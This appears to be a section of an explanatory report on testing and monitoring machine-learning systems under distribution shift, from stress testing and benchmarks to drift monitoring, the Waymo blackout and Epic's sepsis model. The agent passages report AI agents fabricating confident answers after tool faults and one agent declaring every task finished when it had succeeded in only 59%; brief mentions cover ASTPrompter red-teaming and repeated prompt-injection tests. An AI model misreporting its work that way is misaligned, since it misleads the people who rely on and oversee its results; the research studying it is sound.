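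Hardening may help more with ordinary change when systems are trained on realistic changes. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that small, mathematically bounded alterations can't capture changes in lighting, weather or cameras, and proposes training against the worst cases of natural variation. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested this on traffic signs, using a learned model of how snow and rain alter a picture. Training on the worst weather the model could produce gave the strongest results and beat ordinary adversarial training. But training on random samples of the same weather did nearly as well with less computing, so realism seems to have mattered more than searching for the worst case.

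### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses a model of how likely events are to find the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed it for systems that act over many steps, such as aircraft and cars. Searching only for the worst case is often uninformative for these systems, because a failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve too late for any driver to avoid it.

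The system runs in a simulator, and a search algorithm plays the environment. At each step t, the algorithm chooses a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn. A probability model gives the chance p(w | s) of that disturbance in the current situation s. The goal is to

maximise p(w₁ | s₁) × p(w₂ | s₂) × … subject to the run ending in failure

The algorithm learns from a reward with three parts:

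- At each step it receives log p(w | s), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses d, a measure of how far the system was from failing.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total, provided the bonus is large enough. Suppose three mild gusts with a probability of 0.1 each would cause a crash, and so would one violent gust with a probability of 0.0001 followed by two calm steps at 0.9 each. The mild sequence has a probability of 0.001 and scores −6.9 before the bonus. The violent one has a probability of 0.000081 and scores −9.4, so the algorithm ranks the mild sequence higher. The penalty d guides the search before it has found any failure, since the penalty is smaller for a near miss than for a wide one.

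Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The team took 100 starting situations from a statistical model built on US radar data. The algorithm controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction from ACAS X, and the pilots obeyed each first instruction after five seconds.

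The search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 situations. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. In one near collision, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In the other 82 situations, the researchers couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

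They also adapted the method to compare two systems, rewarding the search when one failed and the other didn't. They first searched 2,700 starting situations for near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system, and kept the ten best-scoring sequences for each situation. Of these 27,000 sequences, 28 contained such a near collision. A separate search of the same size found 39 that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X. A company could use the same comparison to check whether an update has introduced new failures.

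The answer is reliable only if the probability model is accurate. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) had the algorithm control pedestrians at a crossing and the noise in a car's sensors. It found collisions by exploiting the fact that the simple driving program ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The team assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course, but real pedestrians may react to the car, which would make a different collision the most likely.

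Rewarding a search algorithm for choosing likely disturbances can also teach it to choose only ordinary events and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Their alternative, Go-Explore, found failures in a driving simulation even without a measure of distance to guide it.

Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failure, but not an overall failure rate. Importance sampling can estimate that rate by simulating rare events more often than they occur, then correcting for the oversampling. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this technique to cars on the market. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models, with a reward for finding likely text that leads to unsafe output.

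### When one result is evidence for the other

For most purposes, passing either a penetration test or a drift test is no evidence that a system would pass the other. There are two narrow exceptions. Resistance to small attacks is some evidence that an image model will handle noise, blur or slight differences between video frames. A proof that no change within a limit can cause an error also covers every ordinary change within that limit, but a failed attack doesn't provide that proof.

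Failure on one kind of test is a better guide to the other kind than a pass is. A model that makes many mistakes under mild random noise almost certainly has errors nearby that an attacker can find. Ford and colleagues also found that several published defences already broken by stronger attacks gave no improvement under noise. A noise test takes little effort, so testers can use it to screen out defences that only make the attacker's search harder. They should also report any failure in a drift test to the security team, since a thief who learns which payments the detector misjudges can make more of them.

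When drift makes the payments company's fraud detector less accurate, the usual remedy is to train it further on recent payments. In experiments by Li and colleagues, further training could keep accuracy high while more than halving accuracy under attack. Those experiments used image models, and a fraud detector may behave differently. But if the detector's accuracy under attack did fall, the company's ordinary accuracy check would not reveal it, so the company should repeat the evasion test whenever it retrains the detector.

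## How is resistance to changed conditions measured before deployment?

The payments company needs to know how well its fraud detector will work under changed conditions before its customers change their habits. Its testers can alter existing data in measured steps, use data from a real place or period that was left out of the model's training, or simulate conditions for which they have no data.

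### Disturbing data in measured steps

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and heavy compression, to the ImageNet test photographs. Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of the test set.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares the model with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

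CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Suppose that as fog thickens, a model gets 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the photographs wrong, while AlexNet gets 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% wrong. The model's corruption error for fog is 165/350, or 47%.

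ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% in 2019, a figure now only of historical interest. In 2025, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues reported an mCE of about 20% for DINOv3, a far larger image model from Meta.

A model can have a good mean corruption error (mCE) even if its accuracy drops sharply once a corruption becomes severe. A model with error rates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 90% in increasingly thick fog would also have a corruption error of 47%, but it would be useless in the thickest fog. Anyone who needs to know when a system will fail has to look at its error rate at each severity.

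A model can lower its mean corruption error (mCE) by becoming more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich calculated a relative version that first subtracts each model's error on unaltered photographs, and by that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that artificial corruptions are an imperfect substitute for real change.

### Holding back real places and times

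WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, uses naturally occurring differences. In one task, a model decides whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The images come from five hospitals, which differ in how they stain slides and capture images (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*). Koh and colleagues trained models on images from three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings and kept the fifth for the final test. Their standard model averaged 93.2% accuracy on new images from the three training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the fifth.

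A developer who shuffled all the images together before setting some aside for testing would have missed this drop, because the training and test sets would both have included images from every hospital.

The 70.3% is also out of date. In 2022, Kumar, Shen and colleagues reached over 96% at the fifth hospital by adapting a large model already trained on many other images. But researchers have tried so many methods on this one hospital that some may work well there by luck. Those results may not carry over to other hospitals, so a hospital considering buying such a model should test it on its own slides.

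Testers can hold back data from a later period in the same way. The payments company could train its detector on payments from January to June and test it on payments from September. Yao, Choi and colleagues did this with several kinds of data in Wild-Time, a 2022 successor to WILDS, and found that performance fell by an average of 20% on the later data.

### Simulating conditions

Held-back data can only contain changes that have already happened somewhere. To test for a new payment method or a rare emergency, testers have to simulate the conditions, which requires both realistic inputs and the right answer for each one.

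*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. If customers start listening less, more of them will cancel. A database fault that records no activity for customers who listen as much as ever can change the model's inputs in the same way, but it doesn't change how many customers cancel. To simulate the fault, testers would blank out activity records and keep the original record of who cancelled. To simulate the change in habits, they would include more customers who listened less, along with whether those customers cancelled.

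A simulation also contains only the changes that someone thought of. Leest and colleagues note that earlier studies of faults and shifts fixed their scenarios at the design stage.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, the measure that Taori and colleagues used, is a simple subtraction:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from ordinary data

To make the prediction, researchers test many models on both kinds of data and fit a line through the results. They usually stretch the accuracy scale near 0% and 100% first, because a rise from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%.

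Suppose the line predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on ordinary data will score 68% on shifted data. If the model scores 72%, its effective robustness is 72 − 68 = 4 percentage points. A second model has 90% accuracy on ordinary data and a predicted score of 81%, but it scores 79%, so its effective robustness is −2 points. It still makes fewer mistakes on the shifted data than the first, so a company choosing between the two would probably want it. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method did more than raise accuracy in general.

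The prediction is unreliable if the models don't lie close to the line. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found a close fit for many datasets, but a much weaker one for some artificial corruptions and for the WILDS hospital images. Copies of the standard WILDS model that differed only in the randomness of training varied in accuracy by several percentage points at the fifth hospital. Accuracy at familiar hospitals is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at a new one.

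The comparison is also less reliable when the models were trained on different data. ImageNet is typical of the training data for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on pictures from all over the internet. The second model may look unusually robust partly because the line underestimates its general performance.

### Turning a score into a test plan

The payments company can't tell from these scores whether its own detector is good enough. For that, it needs a plan that begins with the operating conditions, the circumstances in which the system is supposed to work. The company might write that the detector handles card payments and phone transfers, that phone transfers make up at most half of all payments, and that at most 5% of payments lack information about the customer's device.

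The testers then list plausible changes. Past incidents, suppliers' release notes and the company's own plans are good sources. The list should include both changes in what customers do and faults in how the company records it, a distinction that Leest and colleagues draw.

Next, the company decides how large a drop in performance it will accept. For example, if the detector now catches 90% of frauds, the company might accept 85%, provided that false alarms don't increase. It should set this limit before the test, for the same reason that it sets operational objectives before a penetration test.

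The testers now gradually increase each change. Suppose they delete device information from a growing share of payments, and the detector catches 90% of frauds when it has that information and 60% when it doesn't.

| Payments without device information | Frauds caught |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 40% | 78% |

The detector crosses the limit when about 17% of payments lack the information. That is well outside the stated operating conditions, so the detector passes, and the company learns how large its safety margin is. The report should include the figure's margin of error. If the test included 1,000 frauds, each measured percentage could be off by about two percentage points, and the true crossing point could be between roughly 10% and 25%.

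Changes also need testing in combination. Losing the device information for 10% of payments lowers the share of frauds caught by three percentage points, which is acceptable. If a surge in phone transfers lowers it by another three, the detector may catch only 84% of frauds when both happen at once, although it passed each test separately.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they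 added to the congestion.

Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called this an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He told the magazine that it did not look like a software failure in the cars.

At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo declined to tell California's regulator how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing three weeks later, Waymo (2026) said that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated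 in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and not all of them happened at dark signals.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though this figure appears to count stops rather than cars. It also says that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

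Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Its published accounts don't mention any test of an outage on this scale. A test with one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well, because the problem was the number of cars that needed help at the same time. If the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, for example, hardly any cars wait when 30 requests arrive each minute. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten cars every minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request waits five minutes for an answer. A tester who raised the number of requests step by step would have found the rate at which the queue starts to grow.

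Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and a way to notify its cars that a district has lost power so that they send fewer. But according to SFCTA, it declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't work out how large an outage the service could now handle.

### Agents on changed web pages

An agent's operating conditions include the websites it visits, the tools it calls, the format of the data it receives, and its language model, which the supplier may replace.

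In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites and gave agents 149 tasks on them, such as filling in forms or searching for products. The agents attempted each task on the unchanged site and under six kinds of disturbance. A script counted the intermediate goals, or checkpoints, they reached. The table shows the results for two models from 2025.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini |
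|---|---|---|
| Unchanged site | 55.0% | 61.4% |
| Distorted layout | 41.6% | 54.8% |
| Cluttered page code | 51.5% | 57.9% |
| Actions fail at random | 47.7% | 54.0% |
| Pop-up windows | 42.3% | 50.3% |
| Double-click needed, with a notice | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Double-click needed, without a notice | 28.9% | 33.7% |

People reached every checkpoint in all seven conditions. The agents did worst when some buttons needed a double-click, a change that many people would work out in seconds. Part of the loss may come from the limit of 100 steps per task, since Claude Opus 4.5 used an average of 94 steps when there was no notice. Bai and colleagues can adjust the severity of most disturbances but reported results only for a moderate level, so the experiment doesn't show at what severity performance begins to collapse.

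In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested how AI models handle changes that websites have gone through. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on different periods of the web, and set the same 231 goals on every design. One small open model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links. Its success rate ranged from 2.6% on the oldest design to 21.4% on the fourth. When it read the page's code instead, its success rate ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. People succeeded 97.1% of the time on every design.

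Training on a single design made another small model, Qwen-3 4B, more brittle. Training on the oldest design cut its success rate on the fifth, which represents today's web, from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training on five designs raised its success rate on the sixth, which was left out of training, from 23.0% to 29.7%. Ishmam and Marino didn't test much larger models, which may behave differently.

When a whole page changes, testers can't tell which part confused the agent. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, therefore change one control at a time. For example, an agent booking a train picks the date from a pop-up calendar in one version and types it into a box in another, while the instructions and the definition of success stay the same. The sensitivity gap for that control is

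Δ = success rate with the original control − success rate with the changed control

Emelyanov and colleagues haven't published these gaps yet, but their results show why testers shouldn't rely on an agent's own report. One agent declared every task finished, though it had succeeded in only 59% of them according to the websites' logs.

Testers who can't edit a website can interfere with the connection to it. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) did this by placing a proxy between the agent and the site, without changing the agent's code or the site. The proxy could delay pages by ten seconds, replace them with error messages or hold back the scripts that make buttons work. Agents' success rates dropped significantly on three existing sets of web tasks.

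### Agents with faulty tools

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that required files, databases and web services. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as a locked database, a denied permission or a result with some of its rows missing. In every task, the agent could still reach the right answer another way or honestly report failure. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents' success rates ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. In 6% to 26% of runs, depending on the model, the agent confidently gave a false answer.

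The kind of fault affected the results more than the choice of model did. When a tool denied permission, the agents admitted failure 78% of the time and gave a false answer 15% of the time. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a false answer 38% of the time. In one case, an agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. The 38% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the result contained nothing for the fault to damage.

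*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials in which a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those in which it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% was probably not real detection. Telling them in the prompt to check each result didn't help.

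Kraishan also measured how much an agent's results vary without any faults, and found that two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the faults tested, only a missing tool clearly reduced this agreement, to 39.9%. Timeouts and renamed fields may do more harm in real use than in this test, where each fault occurred only once per trial and the tool then worked again.

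The connection to the language model can fail too. A test called AgentChaos injects faults into that connection, and these faults have lowered success rates by up to 50 percentage points, according to the survey of related work in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026).

Better software around the agent can prevent some of these errors. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that uses mostly ordinary code to compare the agent's answer with what the tools returned, and sends doubtful answers back for correction. The monitor raised the share of correct results from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. The payments company could test its dispute assistant by having the payment-history tool return only half of a customer's transactions and checking whether the assistant notices before it decides on a refund.

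### New versions of the model

Suppliers of language models retire old versions, sometimes with only 60 days' notice. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the old model had shut down, though not all of the applications were in active use. One application identified every dog as a golden retriever, which hid the failure. Only 4.5% of the descriptions of relevant changes mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Some programmers may have tested without saying so, and companies may be more careful than the owners of public projects.

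A higher average score doesn't mean that a new model version is safe to install, because it may still do worse on some questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times. They called a question reliably worse if the chance of a correct answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse while 11.3% became reliably better. When the researchers randomly swapped the version labels to see what chance alone would produce, they found almost no such changes. They had chosen tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for these models, so a company with simpler tasks might see fewer such changes.

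From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but they can stop a program that expects an exact format. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recorded similar problems with several versions of Claude, including one that wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function that had passed its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 also failed one of them the next day. The supplier may have made an unannounced change, or the failure may have been chance.

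The effect of upgrading a model can depend on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant passages of text were to a search and compared the grades with people's. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with a simple prompt but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt that used a list of questions. Similarly, if penetration testers upgrade the language model that evaluates their attacks, the measured attack success rate may change even though the system under attack has not.

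*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a routine for such upgrades. A company runs a fixed set of tests on the new version, rewrites the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeats this until every test passes. It then runs regression tests on its current workload and adds any new failures to the fixed set. The software company Tursio took a couple of months to complete its first migration, and the routine cut that to a couple of weeks. The payments company would have to start well before the old model's shutdown date. It would also have to repeat its prompt-injection tests, since a planted ticket that failed against the old version may work against the new one.

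## How is a deployed system monitored for harmful change?

The payments company can't monitor its fraud detector in the simplest way, by counting its mistakes every day, because it doesn't yet know which of today's decisions were mistakes. As Leest and colleagues note, a fraud may come to light only after an investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback, and a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. If the detector blocks an honest payment and the customer pays another way, the company may never learn of the mistake.

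The company also has to decide how much change is harmful. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use this rule:

average error since deployment > error before deployment + tolerance

If the detector used to be wrong 4% of the time and the company tolerates an increase of two percentage points, the alarm should sound when the error rate rises above 6%.

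There are four main ways to look for such a change. In the table, a label is the correct answer for a case.

| Approach | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare input distributions | Old and new inputs | Whether a change does any harm |
| Estimate performance without new labels | Old labelled cases and new inputs | A change in the correct answers |
| Track disagreement between models | Several versions of the model and new inputs | Mistakes that all the versions share |
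| Label a small sample | Correct answers for a few recent cases | Rare problems |

### Comparing old and new inputs

A common measure of change in a feature is the population stability index (PSI). The company sorts the feature's values into groups, compares each group's old share with its new share, and adds up the results:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose payments used to be half by card and half by phone, and are now 30% by card and 70% by phone. The PSI is

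0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate shift. But the index doesn't measure harm. Here it is 0.17 whatever the detector's error rates are. If the detector gets 1% of card payments and 8% of phone payments wrong, the shift raises its overall error rate from 4.5% to 5.9%. If those two rates are swapped, the shift lowers the overall rate from 4.5% to 3.1%. If they are equal, the overall rate doesn't change.

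Leest and colleagues report that engineers rely on such measures even though they correlate only weakly with real losses in performance. A database fault that blanks a group of columns may hardly affect performance, while a short delay in updating one important feature can seriously damage it.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal every change

In the first section's example of concept drift, a new regulation made the company record some customer-authorised transfers as fraud. Suppose these transfers are 2% of all payments, and the detector approves all of them. Its error rate rises by two percentage points overnight, but the payments look the same as before.

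No statistic based on unlabelled payments can detect a change in P(y | x) that leaves P(x) the same. The detector's scores, its confidence and its disagreements with other fixed models all depend only on the inputs x, so their distributions stay the same too. Collecting more unlabelled payments doesn't help, because those from before and after the change have the same distribution. Any method that estimates performance without new labels therefore has to assume something about how the correct answers relate to the inputs.

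### Estimating performance without new labels

Importance weighting assumes that this relation hasn't changed. The company takes old payments with known answers and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. In the card and phone example, each old phone payment counts 1.4 times and each old card payment 0.6 times, which gives the correct new error rate of 5.9%.

Importance weighting goes wrong when a fault changes only the records and not what customers do. Leest and colleagues showed this with their model of cancellations at a music-streaming service. When they set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, importance weighting treated these customers like those who had really stopped listening, and so overestimated how many would leave.

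Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption, that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. It matches new records with old ones and uses the old records' labels. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

| What changed | Assume the old score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
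|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault in the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, it was better to use neither.

Counterfactual model testing, which Leest and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to reproduce both changes on old data:

1. Engineers use the system's logs to find out what broke, such as how many database lookups failed or how old the stored activity data was.
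2. They damage old labelled records in the same way.
3. They weight those records to match today's customers, using only features that the fault did not affect.
4. They run the model on the result and compare its predictions with the known answers.

The researchers tested this by simulating faults in twelve public datasets and three more that were ordered in time. When they removed data from the streaming records, the method's estimate of the F1 score was off by an average of 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. But when data was missing from a set of loan records, assuming no change gave the smallest error for the F1 score, at 2.9 points compared with 3.4 for the method.

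These tests favoured the method because the researchers knew which faults they had introduced. In a separate experiment with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as more of the faults went unidentified. The method also assumes that customers who look alike on the unaffected features still behave as they used to. In a twelve-week illustration with the streaming data, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

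### Tracking disagreement between models

Models trained for the same task on the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen and colleagues use this tendency in D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a 2025 method that needs no labels after deployment.

One monitoring method uses a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. Sampling from this range gives many alternative sets of predictions, as if from many slightly different models. Before deployment, the method draws batches of ordinary cases, measures how often each alternative set differs from the network's usual predictions, and records the highest disagreement rate for each batch. After deployment, it calculates the same rate for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if that rate is higher than in, say, 90% of the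 ordinary batches.

For example, suppose the highest disagreement rate is below 16% in 90% of ordinary batches. If some alternative set differs from the usual predictions on 11 of 50 new cases, or 22%, the monitor raises an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M will detect harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the correct answers. If every alternative makes the same mistake, D3M has no disagreement to detect. The method also requires a model that developers can train with gradients, so it wouldn't work directly on a fraud detector built from decision trees.

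The team tested D3M on three public datasets where models were known to do worse, with alarms set to go off for at most 10% of ordinary batches. On the lymph-node images from an unfamiliar hospital, D3M detected the problem in 89% of batches of 10 images and 99% of batches of 50. On new photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the rates were 40% and 74%. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, detected 97% and 96% on the hospital images and 37% and 83% on the photographs, but it needs the original training data and further training during monitoring.

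D3M was much less reliable on records of heart patients. With batches of 50, it detected 69% of harmful changes on average, but the standard deviation across ten repetitions was 33 percentage points, so a hospital that set it up once could have had a much higher or lower detection rate. Nguyen and colleagues used another hospital dataset to test whether D3M avoids false alarms. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then ran it on later records. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms.

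### Labelling a small sample

A few correct answers can make up for what unlabelled data lacks. Suppose a second model supplies provisional answers for 10,000 recent payments, and by those answers the detector is wrong 6% of the time. Investigators then establish the truth for 200 other payments, chosen at random from the same period. The detector was really wrong on 10% of them, but the second model's answers would have put the figure at 7%. The second model therefore underestimates the error by about three percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

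6% + (10% − 7%) = 9%

If the company used the 10% figure alone, the margin of error would be about 4.2 percentage points either way, because the sample has only 200 payments. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 2.4 points if all 14 mistakes that the second model found among those payments were real. If none were real, the margin is about 5.7 points, which is worse than ignoring the second model. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the second model less weight when its past answers have been unreliable.

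This approach can detect concept drift, because the investigators' answers reflect what counts as fraud now. But the sample has to be random, because checking only the payments that customers complain about would overestimate the error rate. The company also has to investigate some of the payments it blocked, even when nobody has complained. A small sample can easily miss a rare problem. If one payment in 200 belongs to a new kind of scam, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none.

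### Avoiding false alarms

Suppose the company tests every day whether the error rate has risen, at the 5% significance level. When nothing has changed, each test still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, so the company should expect about five false alarms in 100 days. The chance of at least one is over 99%. If it tests 50 features separately each day, it should expect about 250 false alarms in the same period. D3M has the same problem, because its 10% limit on false alarms applies to each batch.

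A sequential test instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. One kind works like a series of bets. To test whether the detector's error rate is above 5%, the company starts with a score of 1 and looks at labelled payments one at a time. It multiplies the score by 1.95 whenever the detector was wrong and by 0.95 whenever it was right. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

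0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1

so the bets are fair. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The company can therefore check the score as often as it likes and raise the alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life. If the error rate has really risen to 15%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 50 labelled payments. At 10%, it takes about 150.

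Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), developed by Zhang and colleagues, combines sequential testing with the corrected estimate. It calculates a lower limit for the average error since deployment, designed to hold at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit for the original error plus the tolerance. The guarantee against false alarms requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to be independent random samples from the same current conditions, but it doesn't depend on how good the second model is or what kind of shift occurs.

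In the experiments, PPRM received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step, and the allowed chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is high for practical use. The first test gradually added noise to photographs. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600, and PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760. A method that used only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800, and a method that used no labels never did.

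In another test, a small language model answered exam-style questions that became harder from step 200. Its error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with PPRM and about step 530 with labels alone. A more accurate second model brought the alarm forward, from step 509 on average with the weakest model to step 450 with GPT-4.1. The second model's answers therefore shorten the delay, but most of it remains when labels arrive this slowly.

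Averaging over the whole time since deployment also delays the alarm when a system that has worked well for years gets worse. Suppose the fraud detector has a 4% error rate for 1,000 days, then jumps to 10%. The average won't pass the 6% limit for another 500 days. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to detect lasting deterioration, and they point to other methods that track the current error rate. The company could also restart the average every month, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

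### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals try to catch it early. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the predictions of Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. At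 the alert threshold in the study, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labeled. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. A hospital that monitored the model against billing codes might have been satisfied with it.

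COVID-19 then changed the patient population. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts about three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many.

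The study didn't measure accuracy, so it is harder to tell whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But if the cancelled patients would never have set off an alert, the cancellations can't fully explain the increase, because removing those patients would have raised the share with alerts only to about 14% and would not have added any alerts. Seriously ill COVID-19 patients were arriving at the same time, and some of the extra alerts may have been justified.

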